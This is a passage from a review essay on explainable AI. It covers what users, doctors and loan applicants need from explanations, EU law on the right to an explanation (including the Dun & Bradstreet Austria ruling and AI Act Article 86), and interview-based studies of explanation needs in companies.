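All of this evidence about users is second-hand. It comes from designers, who may remember the questions they had to solve, or leave out the ones that never reached them. The participants all worked for one company, mostly on tools for analysis and decision support, and volunteered knowing that the interview would be about users' need to understand AI. One researcher did the coding, in frequent discussion with the others. The study also interprets several of its findings through Miller's theory, so it is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it.

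### Trying the bank on end users

Google Scholar listed 434 citations of the IBM paper by May 2023, but Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues found very few studies that had used the bank to investigate what users need (*Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, 2023). The team tried it on 12 art historians, who each spent about 25 minutes using an AI tool to search museum collections for images related to their own research. The art historians thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers did not prompt them to ask for explanations. Three researchers then independently compared each transcript with the bank's 49 questions and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

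They added 11 questions. Two formed a new category about the user interface: what the system lets people do, and what a particular button or menu does. Others were about how a setting affects the results, which museum an image comes from, how many images the tool can recommend, and why it shows certain images before the user has done anything. Participants also asked whether the tool learned from their actions, and they often asked who had made it.

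Sipos and colleagues found some of the original questions hard to tell apart. The same user remark often matched both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" They recommend that a team agree on definitions before using the question bank. They also provide some definitions, but had not yet tested whether other people understood them.

The study covered only twelve specialists using one low-stakes search tool, so it cannot show what loan applicants or patients would ask. But it does show that a list of questions based on what algorithms can answer leaves out things people want to know, even after designers add to it. The study also raises a problem for the view itself, because users can reasonably ask "What does this button do?" and the answer does not explain how or why the system produced an output. If every helpful answer counts as an explanation,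 the term no longer distinguishes explainable AI from good instructions.

### Doctors and patients

If the recipient matters as much as pragmatists think, doctors and patients should often want different explanations of the same diagnosis. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a clinical scenario study that compared physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the patient proxies reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual ones. This gives some support to Wachter and colleagues, who recommended counterfactuals for people affected by decisions. However, someone imagining an illness may not want what a sick person wants, and satisfaction measures how much people like an explanation rather than how well they understand it.

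Kazokas's bachelor's thesis, *Assessing Doctor and Patient explanation and information needs of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), used a scenario about a low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. The patient group preferred long mechanistic explanations, while doctors preferred brief causal ones and were less satisfied overall. A student thesis should not carry much weight, and it is hard to know whether the groups were responding to length or content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) suggests that presentation can matter more than content. Members of the public and medical students initially seemed to understand and trust one attribution method more than SHAP, but much of the difference came from a preference for text.

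In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed Dutch interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts, and found that clinicians' needs also varied with their role and the clinical situation.

### Whether a persuasive falsehood can be an explanation

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that he moved house too often, although the model does not use addresses. The answer is short and names a cause, and if his neighbour has never moved, it also gives a reason why she got the loan and he didn't. He believes it and stops asking. If the recipient decides what counts as a good explanation, this false answer seems to be one.

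The 2018 paper on goodness criteria raises the same objection about medicine, arguing that if the only aim were to make more oncologists trust a diagnosis, we could hypnotise them. A fluent explanation may be enough to win some people's trust. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people using an AI dermatology tool. Persuasive explanations made lay people more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right, but the effect was much weaker among people with clinical training.

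Miller's reply is that truth and likelihood are important in explanation, which he says explicitly, and that his four conclusions are about which causes to mention and how. *XAI-P-T* (2020), a review that summarises his survey, adds that people judge explanations by whether the causes are true. But the applicant has no way to check whether the model used his address, so he can judge only by what he believes.

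A better reply is that a pragmatic theory need not let the recipient's opinion decide whether an explanation succeeds. The 2018 paper argues that such a theory can be "reasonably non-subjective", and the emphasis on purpose in *Explanatory pragmatism* suggests one way to make it so. An explanation can be judged by whether it serves the recipient's purpose, and the recipient can be wrong about that. The applicant wants a loan. If he stays at the same address for five years and changes nothing else, the model will refuse him again, so the explanation failed however satisfied he was with it.

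This reply depends on whose purpose counts. If the lender's purpose is to avoid complaints, the story about the address works very well. MYCIN's developers included acceptance and persuasion among their reasons for explaining, and the idea of a purpose doesn't exclude either. To exclude them, pragmatists have to add that the recipient's interests come first, which is a moral claim and not part of a theory of explanation.

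Useful falsehoods are harder to exclude. "The model refuses everyone with high debt" is false, but an applicant who believes it and pays off his debt will get the loan. It is a good explanation for him if we judge it only by his purpose. It would be a bad one for someone whose only problem is debt, because she might never apply for a loan that the model would have approved. A pragmatist who wants to reject it in both cases has to require truth as well as usefulness, as Miller does.

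## The view that an explanation is what the law owes the person affected

Pragmatists struggle to say whose purpose an explanation should serve. Under European data protection law, the explanation goes to the person the decision is about and has to help them understand the decision, correct the data behind it or contest it.

The main source is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 lets people ask an organisation that makes automated decisions about them for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. If an organisation makes such decisions on the basis of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in the preamble.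 Scholars therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, as State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues recount in *The explanation dialogues* (2025).

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the company had assessed her, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which did little to explain the refusal.

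The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from saying more, and lost in 2019. It still provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had done enough. CK then challenged the city's decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna. An expert appointed by that court listed the minimum she should receive:

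- the personal data the company had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the answer.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what "meaningful information" requires. The Court reasoned that the right's purpose is to let people contest decisions effectively, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons. Article 15 therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the test is whether the person can understand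 which data the company used and how.

A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation fails this test because it is not concise and intelligible enough. The million printed weights that Erasmus and colleagues would accept as an explanation would fail too. The lender's four-row table is a complete account of the model, but it has a better chance because the Court objected to complexity rather than completeness. A company with a complicated model still has to explain it.

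The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It also held that the company had to explain how it had reached the score behind the refusal if that score differed from the one CK received. A lender could not meet this duty by attributing a refusal to an address that its model never used.

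A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same rule applies when the information includes other people's data, so CK had no automatic right to the list of scores that the expert wanted her to have. She may have to rely on the authority or court to check that the explanation is true.

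Dun & Bradstreet only supplied the score, and the operator made the decision. The Court had already dealt with this kind of arrangement in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

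### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a human makes the final choice. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

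Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but no system yet counts as high-risk. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems without changing the date for Article 86. For uses such as employment and credit assessment, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. When the European Commission proposed the delay, its slides, in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), stated that Article 86 would have no practical effect in the meantime. Even after December 2027, the Act will generally cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly.

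The refused applicant may never need Article 86, because it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026) argues that the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive provides this right for credit scoring. Under the directive, a consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and can request human intervention and a review. These rights cover any assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee sign each refusal. They apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

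A shorter answer may be enough in the United States, where a lender must state the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Under the official commentary quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), these must be factors that the lender's system actually scored, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. The lender might therefore need to tell a refused applicant only "Low income; high debt", without explaining how the two combined. The American regulator had also told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving reasons. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains in force, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports.

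### A letter to the refused applicant

To meet the Court of Justice's test, the lender might write:

> We refused your application because an automated system gave you a risk score of 60, and we refuse anyone who scores 50 or more. The system based your score on your low income and high debt. Having both adds more to the score than the two would add separately. You would have scored 20 if your debt had not been high, or 30 if your income had not been low, and we would have lent to you in either case. We enclose the income and debt figures we hold for you, and the limits we use for "low" and "high". You can ask us to correct the figures, tell us why you disagree with the decision, and ask a member of staff to review it.

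The short letter states which data the lender used and how. Without the enclosed figures, the applicant could not discover, for instance, that the lender had counted a debt he had already repaid. The Court treats access to such data as a separate right under Article 15, but the applicant needs both the explanation and the data to check the decision.

He still does not learn why having both problems is so much riskier than having one, how many people with a score of 60 would have repaid, or why the lender set the limit at 50. He also has to take the lender's word for how it calculated the score.

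The letter was easy to write because the model has only two inputs. A lender with hundreds of inputs would have to choose which changes to mention, and the judgment gives no method for choosing.

### What banks, supervisors and experts make of such duties

Some of the difficulties were apparent before the judgment. In 2021, De Nederlandsche Bank's *Perspectives on Explainable AI in The Financial Sector* reported interviews on consumer credit, money laundering and credit-risk management with three large Dutch banks and two supervisors, the central bank itself and the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM). For each topic, the researchers held one semi-structured interview at each institution that took part in it, with staff who had developed or oversaw the systems. All the participants then met to agree on the main findings.

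The supervisors and banks disagreed about how much explainability an AI system needs. For consumer credit, the AFM was interested in all ten types of explanation that the study listed, from the reasons for a single outcome to the training data and the people accountable for the system. It expected lenders to comply with lending standards in every case. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation, because the participants were unsure whether some of what a supervisor asks for is explanation or just the information that supervisors normally require.

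According to the study, model developers are the most important recipients of explanations in consumer credit. The study reports that explaining a model to customers was technically possible, but that a bank would first have to find out which explanations different groups of customers could understand, and might need an interactive system. One bank used a simple model with ten variables to flag mortgages in traffic-light colours, but chose not to show its own employees exactly how the model worked, in case they manipulated it.

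The study included no interviews with customers, and the agreed findings may understate the disagreements. But it shows that banks and supervisors could use the same definition of explainable AI and still disagree about what it required.

State and colleagues asked legal experts whether common explanation methods would satisfy the GDPR. The researchers showed them explanations of an automated credit decision, including Shapley values and contrastive examples, and collected nine valid questionnaires and six follow-up interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and the researchers could not conclude that any one method complied. The experts were more likely to consider an explanation compliant if it helped people exercise their rights, which is close to the Court's reasoning.

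State and colleagues used a small, hand-picked sample and designed the study while the AI Act was still a draft, so the results don't show how courts would rule now. They are still fairly strong evidence that showing an applicant a chart of Shapley values is not a safe way to comply. If lawyers who work on AI found such explanations difficult, most borrowers probably would too.

*From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews about the AI Act with eight of the 50 people contacted. The interviews, held between December 2024 and March 2025, focused on the Act's requirements that users can interpret a high-risk system's output and that humans oversee the system, not on Article 86. Participants said that explainability had no agreed definition and should depend on the audience, and one called tools like SHAP too technical for most end users. They also complained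 that the Act does not specify what counts as transparent and that many organisations lack the expertise to use explanation tools.

Several participants feared that companies would respond with superficial explanations, just "checking the box". This was a prediction, not a description of explanations companies had already given under the Act. Two said that interpretability reduces accuracy, but the comparisons of models for tabular data mostly do not support this. Only one of the eight participants was a legal expert; the others included consultants, a data engineer and two researchers in explainable AI. The paper attributes the same remark about regulatory testing schemes to two different participants, so its individual quotations need some caution.

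### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

The applicant may fully understand the lender's letter and still have no grounds for overturning the refusal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that standard explanation methods generally have this problem. They distinguish recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and changes their situation, from contestation, in which the person argues that the decision was wrong.

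A refusal can be wrong in two ways. It is *normatively* incorrect if the applicant would in fact have repaid the loan. It is *epistemically* incorrect if the lender misjudged the risk. By its own standards, the lender should lend when

p(x) > τ,

where p(x) is the true probability that someone with characteristics x will repay, and τ is the lowest probability that the lender accepts. It does not know p, so it uses a model's estimate, and it may also have recorded x incorrectly. Some people who meet the threshold will still default, so an epistemically correct decision can be normatively incorrect.

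Suppose a lender refuses someone who owes $20,000, and a counterfactual shows that it would have accepted him if he had owed $19,900. He might reasonably object that two people so alike should get the same decision. But even if he is right, the mistake may be accepting someone who owes $19,900 rather than refusing him. LIME has the same problem. If it shows that asking for a larger loan would improve his chances, the model is probably wrong somewhere near his case, but it may still be right about him. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such methods, even combined with sound intuitions, reveal only errors in the neighbourhood of a case.

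They propose three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reverse a decision:

- *Predictive multiplicity*: other models with equally good support disagree about the applicant.
- *Incorrect feature values*: the lender has a fact wrong, and correcting it would change the decision.
- *Neglected overruling evidence*: the model ignored something that would change the decision, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

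They argue that people already have some rights to this evidence under the GDPR. The applicant could find the last two kinds himself if he knew which data the lender had used, but he could hardly produce the first, because he would need the lender's data and the means to train other models.

This is a good objection to treating a counterfactual as proof of error, but a weaker objection to the legal right. The GDPR lets people contest a decision without first proving it wrong, and an explanation can help them decide what to question. Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately leave out disputes about the lender's own standards. A decision can be unlawful even if the prediction was accurate. Górski notes that an explanation can reveal that a model discriminates by age, which the applicant can use in court.

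Górski nevertheless thinks that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the consumer learns nothing useful. Drawing on the philosophy of science, he distinguishes how someone reached a conclusion from what justifies it, and argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification. The directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances. Górski would require the lender to say why low income and high debt justify a refusal under that rule, for example because the applicant could not afford the repayments. This justification would fill the largest gap in the letter. He argues from legal analysis and experience of building such systems, not from a test of whether borrowers find justifications more useful.

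A lender can also write a convincing justification for a decision it made on other grounds. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes the same danger in American credit law, where a lender could give a harmless reason for a refusal that was really based on a protected characteristic if explanations did not have to be faithful. Górski wants lenders to provide both a justification and an explanation of what the model did, which avoids this danger only if the explanation is accurate.

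## What interviews and fieldwork in companies can and cannot show

The five views disagree about what an explanation must be, but none can show what engineers or loan officers ask for when a system produces an odd result, or what they do with the answer. Finding out requires interviewing them or watching them work, which few researchers in the field do. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched for papers on explainability and interpretability and found 18,254. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a method, and only 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, reported a study with people. Keyword searches miss some papers, but this one would have to have missed well over a thousand such studies to change the conclusion that they are rare.

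### How a qualitative study works

Most of the evidence from companies is qualitative, meaning that researchers look for patterns in what people said and did instead of measuring something across a large sample. Interviewers usually pick people who know the subject and try to include different kinds, such as newcomers and veterans, whereas pollsters pick people at random so that they resemble the population. Many researchers stop at saturation, when new interviews no longer bring up new themes. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, aimed for saturation rather than a representative sample, and acknowledges that its methods do not suit strong causal claims. If three out of four engineers interviewed ask for confidence scores, researchers cannot conclude that three-quarters of all engineers want them. But even one engineer who asks for something that no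 explanation tool provides has shown researchers a need that nobody had listed.

In a semi-structured interview, follow-up questions can make a vague answer specific. If an engineer says he wants a system to be "transparent", the interviewer can ask what he would have done differently last week if it had been.

*Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposite problems with asking people which explanations they want. People who hear about a particular explanation tend to say they want it because they see no downside, which an earlier paper named the "why-not mentality". An open question avoids this, but people then have to imagine what they might have wanted and may get it wrong (hypothetical bias). One earlier experiment avoided both problems by offering explanations at every point in a program and recording which ones people requested, but this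 method requires someone to write all the explanations first.

Observation also helps, because people often show that they are stuck. Deters and colleagues asked 66 people about recent times when they had needed an explanation of software, and what they had done. In 82 of the 99 cases where people did not know how to operate the program, they described behaviour that the software could have detected, most often going back and forth between screens. For privacy and security, they described such behaviour in only one case in 11. Someone who only watches users would probably miss most of their worries about privacy.

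Long-term fieldwork can show how a practice develops. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months following a Norwegian team building a system to predict infants' risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos. Nine infants took part in the hospital trial. After each one, clinicians gave the team feedback, and the team decided what to build before the next infant arrived. An interviewer who came at the end would have learned which explanation the team had settled on, but Sporsem and colleagues could also trace how the team arrived at it. The study shows that needs can develop this way, but with only one team and three clinicians, it can't show whether they usually do.

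The researcher then has to make sense of the transcripts and notes. Coding means attaching a short label to each relevant passage, such as "wants to know where to look", and grouping the labels into themes. The labels may come from a list that the researchers wrote beforehand or from the transcripts themselves. Since this takes judgement, two people often code the same text separately and calculate how far they agree beyond chance. One common measure is

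κ = (p − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q),

where p is the share of passages that both coders labelled the same way and q is the number of labels available. A κ of 0 is what random labelling would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. High agreement means that two people applied the labels consistently, but they may still have misunderstood the person who was speaking.

Finally, researchers compare people, roles, companies or methods. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods of asking employees at a German IT consultancy what they wanted explained about the company's personnel software. The participants in this table first answered freely, then added to their answers after seeing a list of types of explanation need.

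| Method | Participants | Distinct needs | Distinct needs per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | 6 | 27 | 4.5 |
| Interviews | 9 | 133 | 14.8 |
| Online survey | 188 | 364 | 1.9 |

Interviews yielded the most needs per person, but only 25 needs came up in both the interviews and the survey. The survey missed more than 100 needs that nine interviewees had mentioned, and the interviews missed more than 300 from the survey, so neither list was close to complete. The exact overlap depends on judgements about when two needs are the same, and one person made most of those judgements. The software studied was also ordinary personnel software, which may raise different questions from AI.

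A survey is better suited to showing how common a need is, although only 188 of the 895 people who started this one gave usable answers. None of the three methods can show whether meeting a need helps. An engineer who asks for confidence scores might make worse decisions with them. To find out, researchers would have to compare her work with and without the scores.

### Four interviews at Infineon

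Mević and Krivić (2026), in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, interviewed four people at the semiconductor manufacturer Infineon. The study is about virtual metrology, in which a model predicts a property of the product, such as the thickness of a thin film, from the machine's sensor data, so that nobody has to measure it. Two were unit process engineers, who monitor daily production, and two were unit process development engineers, who work on new processes and on "recipes", the settings for a production step. They had worked at the company for 1.5 to 25 years, and their education ranged from high school to a doctorate.

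Each interview lasted about 15 minutes and covered 15 questions, seven of them about the participant's background, which left little time for follow-up. Participants could correct their transcripts before approving them. One researcher then picked out key sentences under each topic, the other looked for recurring phrases in those sentences, and the two agreed on themes. The second researcher worked from the first one's selection, and so could not catch anything the first had overlooked.

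The process engineers mainly wanted help with faults. "I want it to tell me where to look for the error," one said. They wanted to see which inputs the system used and whether the values were within their limits, and they expected it to recognise maintenance work or a change of product. The development engineers wanted a basic understanding of the algorithm, a confidence measure for each prediction, and some indication of whether the prediction was based on enough data. They also wanted to know what would happen if they changed a parameter.

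This interest in confidence contrasts with what Liao and colleagues found at IBM. The designers they interviewed ranked questions about performance last, partly because they doubted that lay users could interpret the figures. That doubt doesn't apply to engineers who already monitor production with statistics.

The Infineon engineers hardly used AI, relying instead on statistics and manual checks for their routine work. Some knew of an AI tool at the company but did not use it, and only one used AI at all, occasionally asking language models for help with coding and research. The engineers were therefore describing what they expected to need from systems they had little experience of, so their answers may be subject to hypothetical bias. Fieldwork in radiology gives much deeper insight into use, because researchers there have watched doctors use AI on real cases.

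Mević and Krivić conclude that the two roles need different explanations, and propose a separate interface for each. This is plausible, but with only two people in each role, the differences could equally come from education, seniority or personality. They also report that existing tools do not match the engineers' needs, partly on the grounds that nobody asked for attribution scores like those from SHAP. But such scores do not appear in any of the published questions, and people who hardly use AI may never have seen one. Mević and Krivić rightly call their findings exploratory and "indicative rather than generalizable". The most valuable results are specific requests that a list of algorithms would not have suggested, such as a system that detects when somebody has just serviced the machine.

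### Common weaknesses and the defences of them

Researchers usually defend small samples by appealing to saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) is based on 20 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, and cites Hennink and Kaiser's finding that similar studies often reach saturation after 9 to 17 interviews. This is a reasonable defence of a list of themes, but not of a claim about how common each theme is. The defence also works best when the participants are fairly alike. The consultancy's survey found hundreds of needs that nine interviewees had not mentioned, so even a study within that range can miss many needs.

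Mević and Krivić instead defend their sample of four by saying they chose people to cover a range of roles, seniority and education. Variety helps a small study find different needs, but it also makes those differences harder to explain, since the participants differ in several ways at once.

Leading questions are a more serious problem in the Infineon study. Few people would answer no to "Would you like to know how AI systems make decisions?" Another question, "What information do you need about AI to trust it?", assumes that information creates trust. All four participants called explainability essential, but participants also said they would trust a system after it had been right for several years, which is a different reason for trust. Interviewers can guard against leading answers by asking about real events, though the Infineon engineers had few examples of AI use to give. The interviewers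 for *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025) asked for specific examples of AI use in each task to limit exaggeration and selective memory, although nobody checked the answers independently.

Another defence is to start with open questions and show people a list only afterwards, as Obaidi and colleagues did at the consultancy. Seeing the list raised the nine interviewees' total from 96 distinct needs to 133. It may have reminded them of 37 real needs, or it may have suggested some of those needs to them, and the study provides no way to tell which.

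Many studies, including those at IBM and the Dutch central bank, also rely on people who speak for users. The argument for doing so is that a designer may have heard from far more users than a researcher could interview. *Requirements for cross-cutting qualities* (Groen, Deters and colleagues, 2026), which covers privacy as well as explanation, recommends separate workshops for the people whose data a system processes and the people who process that data, because their needs can conflict.

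Researchers with ties to the employer can get access and understand the jargon, but participants may be less frank with a colleague. Mević lists Infineon as one of her affiliations. The paper says that using a single interviewer may have introduced bias, and that both researchers worked on the questions and the analysis to reduce it. It does not discuss Mević's affiliation with Infineon.

Confidentiality makes people more candid only up to a point. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), an interview study of AI bias, warns that some participants may have played down tensions at work or idealised their practices to protect confidences or reputations. At Infineon, the researchers removed identifying details, but a manager might still guess who said what, because the company is named and only four people there took part. Letting participants approve their transcripts prevents misquotation but also lets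 them withdraw frank remarks. For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), researchers told AI developers that they could withhold details about their companies, and sent them the questions in advance to help them feel prepared. The paper acknowledges that this may have encouraged answers that made the developers look good.

### Finding needs in written use cases

All of these methods are easier to use when the software already exists. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, a preprint of a forthcoming paper, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027) tried working from use cases instead. A use case is a document that lists the steps by which a user and a system reach a goal, and a company can write one before it has built anything.

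Thirteen employees of the German electricity grid operator Avacon Netz read 12 use cases. Six described Microsoft Teams, which they already used, and six described Envilio, a program for designing electrical grids that the company had only recently introduced. Participants could write down anything they wanted explained beside each step. Each spent 40 to 50 minutes on the task, and their remarks contained 153 needs for explanation, about 12 per person. Of these, 105 concerned Envilio and 48 concerned Teams, although the Teams use cases had slightly more steps. People can be expected to have more questions about a new specialist program, so the difference is some evidence that the answers reflected real uncertainty.

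Two coders sorted the remarks into five kinds of need, with a sixth label for remarks that expressed none. They agreed 76.3 per cent of the time, which gives

κ = (0.763 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) ≈ 0.72.

Two coders can agree that a remark is about the system's behaviour without knowing exactly what its writer wanted to know, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the needs were clear than Burgath and colleagues suggest. The use case documents also influenced what people asked. Sixty-seven needs concerned the system's behaviour, which use cases describe, and only one concerned the look of the interface, which use cases leave out.

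The method requires no interviewer, and it produced about as many needs per person as some interview studies. However, participants had seen a list of types of need beforehand, and the use cases described existing software, which may have made the steps easier to imagine. Burgath and colleagues have not yet tested whether the same needs arise when people use the software. Until they do, the 153 needs are best treated as questions to check with a prototype.

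### Turning a need into a requirement

A need is something a person wants to understand, whereas a requirement states what developers must build, in terms a tester can check. Sporsem and colleagues quote an early definition by Köhl and colleagues, under which an explainability requirement has to specify which group of people the explanation is for, the context, and the aspect of the system to explain. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) reports preliminary findings from Daimler Truck that unclear ideas about explanation at the start led to underspecified requirements, which made it hard to judge whether an explanation was adequate.

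*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this step. The requirements writer first decides whether to answer the user directly, put an explanation in the software, or change the software so that nobody needs one. The writer then drafts the requirement and checks it against ten properties. Several of these, such as clarity and readability, apply to any technical writing. To meet the more demanding ones, a requirement must cover only one thing, be testable, and state who acts, what triggers the explanation, what the system does and what should result.

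A developer could turn the Infineon engineer's wish to know where to look for an error into a requirement such as "When the predicted film thickness is outside its limits, the system shows the process engineer every sensor reading that is outside its specified range." A tester could check this by replaying the data from a past fault.

Obaidi and colleagues built a tool in which a language model drafts requirements and checks them against the ten properties. Six practitioners took an average of 1 minute 51 seconds to write a requirement by hand and 1 minute 25 seconds with the tool. They all wrote by hand first, so practice may account for some of the gain. Eighteen developers rated the requirements, and their ratings showed no significant difference in quality. Both sets of requirements followed the properties, so the comparison does not show whether the properties themselves help. The tool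 also let through some poor requirements. One required explanations to "make the user interface of the mathematics app easier to understand" but did not specify which parts were confusing or when the explanations should appear.

The ten properties leave out correctness, although the practitioners surveyed for the guideline often put it among their top five. Obaidi and colleagues omitted it because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a requirement matches what the user needs. The film-thickness requirement could satisfy all ten properties and still be useless to the engineer if he mostly struggles with faults that occur while every reading is within its range. The developer would have to go back to the engineer to find that out, preferably with a working prototype.

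An older scheme deals with what the explanation itself must contain. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, classify explanations by source, depth and scope:

- *Source* is whether the explanation comes from the process that made the decision or from a separate account of it.
- *Depth* is whether it covers only how the model used its inputs or also how training produced the model.
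- *Scope* is whether it justifies particular decisions or teaches the user about the model more generally.

For the refused loan applicant, "You would have scored 20 without the high debt" concerns the inputs. A deeper explanation would describe the past borrowers whose loans shaped the model. Sheh and Monteath think a plausible explanation is enough when a service robot merely surprises its user, but they consider it vital for correcting faults to know whether the explanation comes from the actual decision process. The Infineon engineer's request is a case of correcting faults.

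## Whose needs explanations serve in companies

Pragmatists expect an engineer and an applicant to need different explanations of the same loan refusal. Whether they are right matters to a company that has paid for explanations for its engineers and wants to know if loan officers and customers can use them too.

The interview studies on this question use the term "end user" loosely. It can mean the loan officer who uses the model's output or the applicant affected by it. A finding about one may not hold for the other.

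### Explanations that stopped at the engineers

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about 50 people at some 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, a start-up that sells such tools, led these interviews and asked what made it hard to deploy models and whether explainability would help. The other 30 or so worked mostly for members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. Bhatt and colleagues asked them which types of explanation their organisations used, who received them and in what context.

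The data scientists without tools mainly wanted to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs and which inputs they could drop. They also wanted a warning when incoming data drifted away from the data used in training, and material for the internal audits that banks require. But one company wanted to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another wanted to answer customer complaints.

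Engineers were the main recipients of explanations in organisations that already used them. Bhatt and colleagues list eight selected cases. Engineers received the explanations in five, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in one each. None of the explanations went to a person affected by the decision. The most common type was feature attributions, usually Shapley values.

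One of the companies analysed drivers' facial expressions on video. Its engineers found that a model meant to detect raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are often smiling. This finding is useful to someone who can retrain the model, but the driver could not act on it.

Another organisation explained credit models for lenders. Before launch, risk analysts used the Shapley values to check whether the model relied on the same facts as a person would. The lenders' support staff could also turn the values into percentages for customers, for example that age accounted for 55 per cent of a decision. Bhatt and colleagues report that customers did not yet see these explanations, although the organisation hoped they eventually would. If the refused applicant were compared with someone who had neither low income nor high debt, his percentages would be 40 for income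 and 60 for debt. These would reassure an analyst that the model uses sensible inputs, but the applicant could easily take them to mean that only his debt is worth tackling, when a higher income would also have got him the loan.

Companies held back because explanations often differed from what domain experts believed, some took too long to calculate, and some could reveal private data. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was too slow, and many of the influential customers were outliers who influenced every driver's premium, so the explanation would have shown drivers people quite unlike them.

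The numbers in this study are approximate and cover only selected cases, so they don't give a reliable share for the whole industry. But the pattern is plausible, and MYCIN's builders also used its explanations daily. The pattern supports the view that an approximation can explain a black box, though mainly to engineers, who can rerun the model or count words in the data when an attribution looks odd.

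### Winning the trust of colleagues

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people at 20 companies. Seventeen of the participants were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The interviews averaged 52 minutes and covered when and why interpretability had mattered in the participants' work, who else it involved and what made it difficult.

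Hong and colleagues sort the people involved with a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders make the model, breakers know the subject, the business or the law well enough to find faults in it, and consumers use its output. The consumers were often employees of the same company as the builders, such as bank representatives.

Much of the work consisted of builders convincing breakers. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors wrote a paper together early in a project, explaining what each input meant and why using it did not risk breaking the law. A data scientist in finance described giving plots and other information to legal, compliance and fair-lending teams over a long period. Once these teams trusted him, his own team could choose models more freely and faced less demanding monitoring. This clearly benefited the builders, but whether it benefited borrowers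 is less clear, because the people responsible for protecting them ended up checking less. Another participant worried that colleagues who all say they trust AI encourage one another to pile assumptions on assumptions.

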